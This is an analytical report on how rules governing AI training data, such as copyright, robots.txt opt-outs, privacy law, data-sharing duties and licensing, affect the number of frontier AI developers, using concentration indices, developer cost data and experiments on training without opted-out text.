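# How rules on training data access shape concentration among frontier AI developers

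## Training data, the rules on access to it, and how concentration is measured

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, including web pages, books, computer code, conversations, worked solutions to problems and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Frontier developers, the few companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time, need very large amounts of it. Copyright, website terms, privacy law, competition law and private deals all affect who may use it. Such rules can raise the cost of building a leading model or reserve some data for a few firms, and either effect could leave fewer companies at the frontier.

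### What developers do with data

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer has a model predict the next token (a fragment of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word) across trillions of examples, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the errors, which produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as highly data- and compute-intensive. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good outputs, judged by human preference or, in mathematics and code, by correctness.

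The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the training stages of a model built on open data. Its developers first pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They then moved on to curated science and reasoning material, followed by longer documents, and finished with example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Pretraining needs a large and broad supply of data, while the later stages need smaller amounts of carefully prepared data. A rule against crawling the web would therefore hurt a developer during pretraining, and a shortage of experts would hurt it in the later stages.

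Outsiders know much less about the leading models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The summaries are still the best first-hand evidence available, and five sources of data recur in them.

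Much of the training data, by volume, comes from the open web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot (a crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl and a company crawler, ClaudeBot.

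Licensed archives contain material that crawlers cannot reach or are not allowed to collect, such as back issues, scholarly books and their metadata. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) records prices from $5,000 per title for HarperCollins books to more than $250 million over five years for News Corp's newspapers. Developers can also obtain printed books without licensing them, and Anthropic reports training on physical texts it acquired.

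Some developers train on platform posts and user logs from their own products. SpacexAI, formerly xAI, trains its Grok models on posts from the social network X, users' conversations with Grok and, for the Grok 4.6 update, anonymised workflow data from the coding tool Cursor, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). OpenAI uses interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings. Some platforms sell such material instead. Google, for example, pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year.

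Commissioned expert work supplies material that existing text lacks. Developers pay professionals to write problems, solutions and judgements, usually at an hourly rate plus a fee to the firm that recruits and checks them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual recurring revenue of one such firm, Mercor, at $450 million, more than the five-year News Corp deal was reported to be worth in total.

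The last source is synthetic data, meaning the outputs of other models. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Smaller developers also use synthetic data on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them rephrased web text, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of openly documented models, reports about 10 trillion. Training on the outputs of a stronger model is called distillation, and it leads to disputes when the stronger model belongs to a rival. Synthetic data lets developers get more use out of human data, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas judge that it cannot fully replace human data for rare cases and new domains.

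### Five kinds of rule

Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, and developers copy works when they store them for training. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts judge case by case. The EU has a text-and-data-mining exception, which permits copying for computer analysis but lets rights holders opt out of commercial uses. A legislature can also create a statutory licence, which lets anyone use the works for a payment set by law or by a public body. The same book may therefore cost nothing to copy under one regime and require a negotiated fee under another. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, cite a Munich court's November 2025 ruling against OpenAI, which held that a model that memorises song lyrics reproduces them in the copyright sense and that the mining exception does not cover this. They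 read the American courts as more receptive to developers.

Sites can restrict access to their data through contract terms and technical blocks, without relying on copyright. They can make visitors accept terms that forbid scraping, put pages behind a paywall, or publish a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should leave alone. The file keeps out only developers that choose to obey it, as OpenAI and Anthropic say their crawlers do. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate control, Google-Extended, which publishers can use to stop Google from using the pages it crawls in training for its Gemini apps. Contracts can also grant access. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use their data for purposes that include training AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google's use of content for AI*.

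Privacy law applies when the data concerns identifiable people, as most chat logs do. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and any new use must be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, identifies these provisions as the ones relevant to training on Gemini chats. Companies respond by asking for consent or offering opt-outs. The effect on competition is hard to predict, because privacy law limits what a platform may do with its own logs but also gives it a reason to refuse them to anyone else.

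Unlike most restrictions, duties to share under competition law widen access. A court or regulator may order a dominant firm to supply an essential facility, which is an input that the firm controls and that rivals need but cannot reproduce. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by imposing duties in advance on the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers, without proof that they have abused their position. Some of these duties are on FRAND terms (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory). Küsters and Kullas raise the possibility of a future rule on "AI conversation portability", which would require a dominant chatbot provider to give users complete, machine-readable exports of their conversations that they could take to a competitor.

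Exclusive licences are private rules agreed between a buyer and a seller, but they can shut other developers out as firmly as a statute. Data is nonrival, meaning that one developer's use of an archive leaves just as much for others, so a seller can license the same archive many times. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences are non-exclusive. Exclusive ones cost more, and they cite the agreement between News Corp and OpenAI as an example. Unlike a high price, an exclusive licence keeps out every developer except the holder, including well-funded newcomers.

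### Concentration, market power and monopsony

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of an activity. Market power is a firm's ability to profitably charge more, or offer less, than competition would allow. Concentration and market power often occur together, but the only two firms in a market may have little market power if new firms can enter easily. A firm with many competitors may also have plenty of market power if its customers cannot switch.

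Monopsony is market power held by a buyer, which can dictate terms because its suppliers depend on it. A newspaper that depends on Google's search engine for readers, for example, is in a weak position to refuse Google's crawler. The Law Society of Ireland reports that the European Commission is investigating whether Google uses publishers' content in AI-generated search answers without appropriate payment or a chance to refuse. Individual authors have even less bargaining power than publishers. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the people who had created the material.

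The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If *n* firms have equal shares, each has 100/*n* per cent, so the index is *n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*. Four equal firms therefore give 2,500, and the extra 500 in the first example is due entirely to unequal shares. *Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2026) explains that squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the index reflects both how few firms there are and how unequal they are.

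Squaring the shares also has a basis in theory. In the economist Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given. A firm's margin over its marginal cost, as a proportion of price, is then *s*/ε, where *s* is its market share as a fraction and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The average margin, weighted by market share, is therefore the sum of the squared shares divided by ε. With an elasticity of 2, an HHI of 3,000 implies an average margin of 0.30/2, or 15 per cent, while ten equal firms would each earn 5 per cent. Frontier developers compete on capability at least as much as on price, so for them this is a rough guide at best.

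US merger authorities now treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2023 merger guidelines lowered the threshold for presuming a merger illegal from the 2,500 set in 2010. A merger must also raise the HHI by more than 100 points to trigger the presumption. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. An evenly divided market has an HHI of 1,667 with six firms and 2,000 with five, so the loss of a single developer could push it above 1,800.

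A data rule would more often affect concentration by causing firms to exit or deterring entry than by causing mergers. Suppose the firm with 10 per cent in the example closes and its customers spread over the other three in proportion to their size. The shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to about 3,580. If all of those customers went to the leader, the HHI would reach 3,800. A very small firm, however, has little effect on the index. If five firms have 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2 per cent and the smallest closes, the HHI rises by only 4 per cent, from 2,968 to about 3,086, while the number of developers falls by a fifth. The change in the HHI is probably the better guide to the effect on the price of a chatbot subscription. The number of developers may matter more for safety, since a developer with 2 per cent of sales can still build a dangerous model, or publish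 research that shows a larger rival to be careless.

### The frontier in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead at the end of 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks and compares it with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta joins them on some measures. In the Arena ranking for 16 to 22 November, based on users' blind votes, Google held the top three places and Meta's Muse Wonder the fourth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. SpacexAI is a fifth candidate. Its Grok 4.5 was among the models that, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), improved the best available trade-off between intelligence and cost in July.

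Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models take to match earlier frontier scores. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek also develop open-weight models. Users may hardly notice the gap. Moonshot's best entry in the November Arena ranking was 22nd, with 1,488 points against the leader's 1,527. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. One can therefore count three, five, or eight or more frontier developers, and a rule might reduce one of these counts without changing another.

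### From a data rule to fewer developers

The argument that data rules matter for safety as well as for prices runs through several steps:

rule → cost or exclusivity of data → entry → number of frontier developers → oversight, safety effort and racing

A duty to license training data would make it more expensive, so some would-be entrants would give up and fewer companies would reach the frontier. Public inspectors, safety teams and rival governments would then face a different industry. A duty to share data should have the opposite effects, though in both cases any step may fail to lead to the next.

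A rule may barely change the cost of data, because developers may ignore it, move the work to a country with looser rules, or replace the restricted material with synthetic data. Sellers may also organise to license their data collectively. Küsters and Kullas describe Really Simple Licensing, a scheme backed by Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers, through which a developer could obtain licences from one collective body instead of negotiating with each site. They are not sure that the leading labs will take part.

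Higher data prices may not change entry, because something else may be the obstacle. Küsters and Kullas consider computing power the most serious bottleneck and rate the competition problem in training data as moderate. But they warn that about $3,000 per work, the rate in Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, is modest for a rich company and could be prohibitive for a small one that has to pay it for a whole corpus.

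The firms that a rule keeps out might never have reached the frontier anyway. If a start-up that builds a legal search tool on a small model fails, the AI industry loses an entrant, but the number of frontier developers doesn't change. A rule in one jurisdiction may also handicap companies there but not their competitors abroad, which would affect which companies are at the frontier more than how many there are.

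The effects of having fewer developers are the least certain. Inspectors overseeing three companies instead of six could give each one twice the attention, but they would have fewer independent models to compare, and governments would find each company harder to confront. A leader whose rivals have dropped out can more easily delay a release for more testing, but worried customers and staff have lost a competitor they might have moved to.

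## Judging whether data keeps new firms out of the frontier

A rule on training data can keep a new firm from the frontier only if access to data is one of the obstacles it faces. Testing this means comparing data with the other obstacles, above all the cost of computing power, and then asking whether the firm could train on other data.

### How concentrated the frontier is

The chatbot market is highly concentrated by use. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, put ChatGPT's share of use in December 2025 at 61.3 per cent, Google's Gemini at 14.6 per cent and Microsoft's Copilot at 12.6 per cent, with all other chatbots sharing the remaining 11.5 per cent. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's share is 73.9 per cent when use is counted by the developer of the underlying model, which is the relevant measure here.

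The frontier is much less concentrated when measured by capability. If every developer near the best available level counts as an equal competitor, there are three, five, or eight or more, depending on how long a lag one tolerates. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October, about twice the general lag that Raschka measured.

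| Market definition | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use by seller, December 2025 | 61.3, 14.6, 12.6, others 11.5 | 4,130 to 4,260 |
| Chatbot use by developer of the model, December 2025 | 73.9, 14.6, others 11.5 | 5,670 to 5,810 |
| Capability, three equal developers | 33.3 each | 3,333 |
| Capability, five equal developers | 20 each | 2,000 |
| Capability, eight equal developers | 12.5 each | 1,250 |

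(The ranges depend on whether the "others" are many tiny firms or a single one.)

The choice of definition changes how much a lost entrant seems to matter. Suppose a data rule stops a ninth developer that would have matched the other eight in capability but won only 1 per cent of chatbot use. Its entry would have lowered the capability index by 11 per cent, from 1,250 to 1,111, but the usage index by only about 2 per cent.

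Shares of chatbot use also leave out much of the business. Anthropic's Claude was within that last 11.5 per cent, yet Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay by usage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Full revenue shares are hard to work out because Google and Meta sell their models inside much larger businesses. Kahn also reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so a large share may not last.

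The rest of this section uses the capability count, which bears more directly on oversight and racing. However, that count can include a company that can match the frontier once but won't stay there for long because it cannot sell enough to pay for the next model.

### Where a frontier developer's money goes

Few developers publish accounts, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has broken down the costs of three developers. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) come from their stock market listing documents. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

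| Developer and period | Total costs | Computing for research and training | Computing to serve users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% with "other" | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Computing power therefore took between 57 and 70 per cent of the money. Newer figures for Anthropic fall in or near that range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. This implies operating costs of $16.98 billion, of which the $8.945 billion for computing is 53 per cent. Kahn gives a conflicting figure of $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing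 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) agrees with the lower total and adds that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the bill had reached nearly $10 billion by the third quarter. That would be about two-thirds of costs at the adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent that Mowshowitz reports, though adjusted margins usually leave some costs out.

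None of these accounts has a line for data. Licence fees and payments to outside experts probably sit under "other", which also has to hold marketing, rent and everything else. So 27 per cent is a generous ceiling for what MiniMax can have paid outsiders for data, and 15 per cent for Zhipu. A ceiling is useful because the effect of a price rise is simple to work out:

percentage rise in total cost = data's share of cost × percentage rise in the price of data

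If data makes up 5 per cent of a developer's costs, a rule that doubles the price of data raises total costs by 5 per cent. At MiniMax, where data makes up at most 27 per cent of costs, the same rule would raise the total by at most 27 per cent. That increase would be significant, but still smaller than the company's computing bill.

The accounts understate spending on data because some of it appears as other expenses: synthetic data as computing, and much of data cleaning as salaries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The other 90 per cent went on experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data, but OpenAI has not published how much went on each. Part of the computing expense that seems to keep new firms out is therefore spending on data.

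### Computing power as the rival explanation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A developer short of chips could try to invent better methods than its richer rivals. Epoch AI doubts that this works, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power and richer companies also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The developer could also copy what others have found. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months, and several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months of its release. But rich companies copy too, and a new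 training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders move on. A third option is to train on the leaders' outputs, which Epoch AI thinks could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It concludes that computing power matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier.

The experience of individual companies fits this fairly well. Anthropic started in 2021 with no search engine or social network and still reached the frontier, with money from Amazon and Google. Meta had billions of users' posts but was outside the top four in November 2024, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise to the top three within 17 months of its founding as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. xAI is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the company had a close relationship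 with X and could use its posts.

AI chips are concentrated among a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025. Alphabet and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) cites a survey that found data centres able to train full-scale models in only 24 countries.

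Data still matters, because even a company that has the chips needs something to train on. Companies short of chips are also the least able to make their own substitutes for data, as the evidence on replacement below shows repeatedly.

### Two readings of the same market

The economists Korinek and Vipra think a few firms may come to dominate the frontier. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to each use is a smaller one, and each answer costs little to produce, so the average cost falls as sales grow. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing beyond the $2.4 billion that Kahn reports as the cost of serving customers. That $6.5 billion was 40 cents for every dollar of revenue. A rival with the same research bill and a tenth of the revenue would spend $4 for every dollar of revenue. Korinek and Vipra add that the best public text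 is running out, which raises the value of private datasets and favours the technology companies that hold them.

Marty and Warin reach a similar view by looking at data. Google has years of search queries, Meta has posts and images, and Microsoft has LinkedIn and GitHub, its networks for professionals and programmers. When sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange began to charge for data that developers had used for free, start-ups had to pay, while companies with their own data avoided the expense. Marty and Warin call such datasets *quasi*-essential, meaning that a rival can operate without them but its product will be less attractive.

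This reading depends on three premises. More data, or more of a particular kind, must keep improving frontier models. The private data must contain something that public or purchasable data lacks. And the cost of lacking it must be large relative to other fixed costs, since otherwise the scale economies come from chips and a data rule hardly changes them. The first premise has reasonable support, though returns diminish. The other two can be tested, and the experiments in the next part bear on them.

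Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue that data is not currently a barrier. Developers can scrape the open web, download free datasets, license archives or buy from data brokers, and an owner earns more by selling to many customers than to one. Better algorithms have often beaten bigger databases, and specialised models need the right data more than they need a lot of it. As evidence they point out that by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. (Korinek and Vipra, using the same ranking, say sixteen.)

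Abbott and Marar's argument also depends on their definition of a barrier to entry, which counts a cost only if it reduces consumer welfare compared with what would happen under a policy meant to fix it. Where capital markets work well and uncertainty is low, they argue, a promising entrant can finance the price of data like any other investment. Their argument therefore holds only if investors will fund newcomers at the necessary scale, sellers don't sign exclusive deals, and scraping stays legal and technically possible. A licensing duty would remove the last condition, so their reassurance about the present market would not apply under such a rule.

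The premise about capital has become harder to judge. Abbott and Marar list sums that independent developers had raised by March 2024, from $321 million for AI21 Labs to $5 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic has now raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and Kahn counts at least $475 billion of commitments to buy cloud computing. An August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. But that case study concerns Anthropic, and investors' enthusiasm for a leader with billions in revenue is weak evidence that they would fund a company with none.

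The count of laboratories also doesn't show that seventeen companies were at the frontier in late 2024. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so passing it twenty months later shows that knowledge spreads quickly. The two camps hardly differ on the facts of 2024. Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition, with prices close to the cost of producing an answer, but they are concerned about what happens as fixed costs keep rising. For judging a data rule, the disagreement is about whether an entrant can replace what the rule takes away, and at what price.

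### Training without the restricted pages

Websites have quickly restricted crawlers' access to their content. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains behind three common training sets. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5 per cent of all the tokens in C4, a cleaned copy of the web, and more than 28 per cent of those from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service barred crawlers from 45 per cent of C4. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 study by Fletcher, which found that 79 per cent of US news sites and about half of the news sites across ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers. In July 2025 the network company Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains.

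Even when a high percentage of sites block AI crawlers, those sites can hold a small percentage of the text. For its *Apertus* models (2025), the Swiss AI Initiative, a group of public universities and a supercomputing centre, checked the robots.txt files of the largest domains in January 2025. It then removed the text of every site that blocked AI crawlers, including pages that others had collected years earlier. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages.

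What that missing text is worth is the subject of *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues. They define a data compliance gap:

gap = performance with the opted-out pages − performance without them

The researchers measured the gap on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the pages and one without. They also took a model trained without the pages and continued training it on them, as a developer might after buying a licence late. The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in biomedicine. This is plausible, since far more sites explain what a cell is than report the results of a drug trial.

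*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, describes models trained only on works in the public domain or under open licences, a stricter condition than removing sites that object. The dataset contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. The team trained two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, and had to repeat some of the text to reach those totals. Both roughly matched Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training length, with better results on science and code and worse ones on everyday common sense. Newer models did much better, including one from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Because that model was trained on at least eighteen times as much data, the comparison cannot separate the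 effect of the licences from the effect of more data.

Apertus is the largest of the three tests. Its bigger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, similar to the amount frontier developers report. On a set of general language tasks, the base model averaged 67.5 per cent, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. It did less well in mathematics and programming.

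How far these results carry depends on scale. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The longer Comma run then comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations and the large Apertus model to 6.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI roughly guesses that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, used 4 × 10²⁵, nearly 500 times as much as Comma and six times as much as Apertus. If training computation kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate Korinek and Vipra cite, a late-2026 frontier model would use about a hundred times as much as Apertus.

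The gap could grow or shrink with scale. It could grow because a large model might learn rare facts that a small model cannot, so removing those facts from the training data would affect only the large model. It could shrink because a large developer can afford more substitutes for the missing data. Nobody has published the same experiment at frontier scale, and only a handful of companies could run it.

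The tests also leave out most of what happens after pretraining, where developers now put much of their effort. They use standard benchmarks, which contain little about recent news or a particular company's software. Text from a blocked site often survives elsewhere in quotations, summaries and copies, so an opt-out harms developers less than a law requiring them to find and remove the works themselves. For general web text, though, the results support Abbott and Marar, because a newcomer that respects opt-outs loses little in general ability. The exceptions are likely to be specialised fields where a few publishers hold most of the material.

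### Making and buying substitutes

A developer can replace missing text with synthetic text. Korinek and Vipra describe this as substituting computing power for data, and the exchange rate is fairly easy to estimate. In November 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 per 100,000 tokens for text from GPT-4o. At that price a trillion tokens would have cost $10 million, and the 8 trillion that Arcee used $80 million. A developer that runs its own model pays much less. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time needs 6 × 10²² operations to write a trillion tokens, about 1 per cent of what it took to train Apertus. (The true cost is somewhat higher, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.)

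The $80 million cost would have been about a quarter of everything MiniMax spent in the first nine months of 2025, but less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. A rule that pushes developers from free text to synthetic text therefore favours those with the most chips, even though it applies equally to all developers.

Synthetic text also has limits that money does not remove. A model can rephrase medical articles in its training data, but it cannot supply the results of trials missing from that data. Abbott and Marar, who expect synthetic data to ease shortages, note research by Shumailov and colleagues in which models deteriorated when trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The risk is smaller in mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically check each answer and discard the wrong ones. Synthetic data can therefore replace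 general prose and checkable problems well, but it is a poor source of new facts.

Developers pay experts to write and check tasks that no machine can check. Any company with money can commission these tasks, since the experts have no reason to work for only one company and newcomers need no archive or platform to start. But the cost adds up. If an expert costs $100 an hour and takes ten hours to write and check a difficult problem, ten thousand such problems cost $10 million. That is 3 per cent of MiniMax's nine-month spending and less than a thousandth of Anthropic's operating costs in half a year.

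Training environments cost more. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the outcome. Building one takes engineers as well as experts. Models quickly learn to solve the easy tasks, so developers keep ordering harder ones. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic did spend that much, it spent more on this one kind of training data than three times MiniMax's entire costs for the first nine months of 2025.

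This changes where to look for a data barrier, because most access rules cover existing text, while a growing share of frontier spending goes on data that developers order or build. Copyright and opt-outs barely affect such data. Exclusive contracts could restrict access to it if a leading developer signed up the best specialist suppliers, but so far the usual obstacle is cost. For reasoning in particular, Epoch AI doubts that companies short of chips can rely on other models' answers alone. They will probably have to build environments themselves and pay for the training in them.

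### Feedback that only a deployed product collects

User feedback is a kind of data with no obvious seller. When people use a chatbot or a coding tool, they rate answers, rephrase failed requests and accept or reject suggested code. The developer can use these signals to find weaknesses and train the next version towards what users prefer. The better version attracts more users, who produce more signals. Marty and Warin illustrate this loop with ChatGPT, whose rapid growth to 100 million users gave OpenAI feedback that smaller competitors could not match. They compare it to Google's search engine, which improved over decades by learning from billions of queries. The FTC has voiced the same worry.

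How much of a lead this gives depends on how fast the benefit runs out. Marty and Warin cite research in which models improve with data according to a power law. If feedback works in the same way, then

error ∝ (amount of feedback)^(−a)

With *a* = 0.1, ten times as much feedback reduces error by 21 per cent. In December 2025 ChatGPT was used 4.2 times as much as Gemini, which would reduce its error by 13 per cent. These figures are illustrative because nobody outside the companies knows the exponent for feedback. They suggest a useful advantage, but one that a rival could overcome with better methods or more chips. Under the same formula, the leader would have half the error rate of a newcomer with a thousandth of its users.

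The history of the market is some evidence against a strong feedback loop between usage and quality. ChatGPT has had far more users than any rival since 2022, so if usage decided quality, OpenAI's lead should have grown steadily. But Google and Meta had overtaken it in the Arena ranking by November 2026. The share of chatbot use held by OpenAI's models also fell from 74.7 per cent in September 2025 to 73.9 per cent in December. However, Google and Meta are poor examples of newcomers because they have billions of users on other products and can offer them a new chatbot within days.

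The feedback loop may matter more in products that people use for long tasks. A rating shows that one answer was better than another, while a log from a coding tool can show which changes a programmer kept, which ones failed and how the programmer fixed them. Developers otherwise pay experts to write similar material.

The effect on entry also depends on who learns from usage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model with an established developer, a later entrant and an independent company that turns a developer's model into a product. As people use the product, the company learns to adapt the established developer's model at lower cost. It would lose some of that knowledge by switching to the entrant, so it tends to stay. The established developer benefits even though it never sees the data and its model doesn't improve. It has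 more difficulty keeping the company as a customer when the company can apply its experience to another developer's model.

The two forms of the loop call for different remedies. If the developer learns from logs, an entrant lacks that data, and a duty to share it might help. If the customer learns, the entrant isn't missing any training data, and tools that make switching easier would help more than a duty to share.

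### A checklist for a single dataset

A dataset can keep firms out of the frontier only if it is scarce, useful and hard to replace. The questions below test for each of these in turn, using a large medical publisher's archive as the example.

1. **Who else holds it or something close to it?** Count the independent sources, and check for exclusive licences. Measure the restricted share in tokens as well as in sites, since the two can differ by a factor of ten. A medical archive is scarce if most of its articles appear nowhere else in full.
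2. **Does a model get worse without it?** Look for paired training runs that differ only in this data, preferably at several sizes, so that one can see whether the gap grows. For biomedical publishers Fan and colleagues found a real loss, but only in small models.
3. **Does the loss affect the abilities that define the frontier?** A weakness in one field may cost a developer some customers without pushing it out of the leading group. The medical archive probably matters more to a company that sells to hospitals than to a general-purpose developer, unless biomedical research becomes one of the main things people buy frontier models for.
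4. **What would the nearest substitute cost?** Price synthetic text, commissioned work and older free copies, then divide by the entrant's total budget and not by the leader's. Rephrased abstracts are cheap. Replacing the trial results would mean running the trials again.
5. **Can a company collect it before it has customers?** Public text and commissioned work pass this test, and so does the medical archive, if the publisher will sell. Usage logs do not.
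6. **Would the entrant reach the frontier if the data were free?** Set the price of the data beside the cost of the chips. If the company could not pay for a frontier training run in any case, free access to the archive may help it build a good medical product, but the number of frontier developers will stay the same.

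## Working out what licensing rules cost a new entrant

A licensing rule determines how much a new entrant pays for training data, when the payment is due, and whether rivals owe it too. The timing and the rivals' obligations matter as much as the amount, so two rules that charge every developer the same total can leave different numbers of developers in business.

### Four licensing regimes

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares four regimes that cover most of the current debate.

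| Regime | What a developer pays, and when | Same terms for rivals? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Only the cost of obtaining copies | Yes | Japan; the US where courts accept fair use |
| Free use with opt-out | Nothing for works left in, a negotiated price for works withdrawn | Only for the works left in | EU |
| Voluntary licences | A negotiated price, often before the product earns anything | Only if the seller agrees | UK, for commercial training |
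| Statutory or collective licence | A published rate, often a share of revenue | Yes | Proposed in India |

Japan has the clearest free-use rule. Since 2019 its copyright law has let anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works and the copying does not unreasonably harm their owners. In the United States, whether a developer can copy works without paying depends on fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market, so a developer may not know for years whether it owes anything.

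The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs from the mining exception. Recital 106, an explanatory passage of the Act, extends this requirement to developers that train elsewhere and sell in Europe. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) presents the recital as Europe's defence against the American view that training is fair use.

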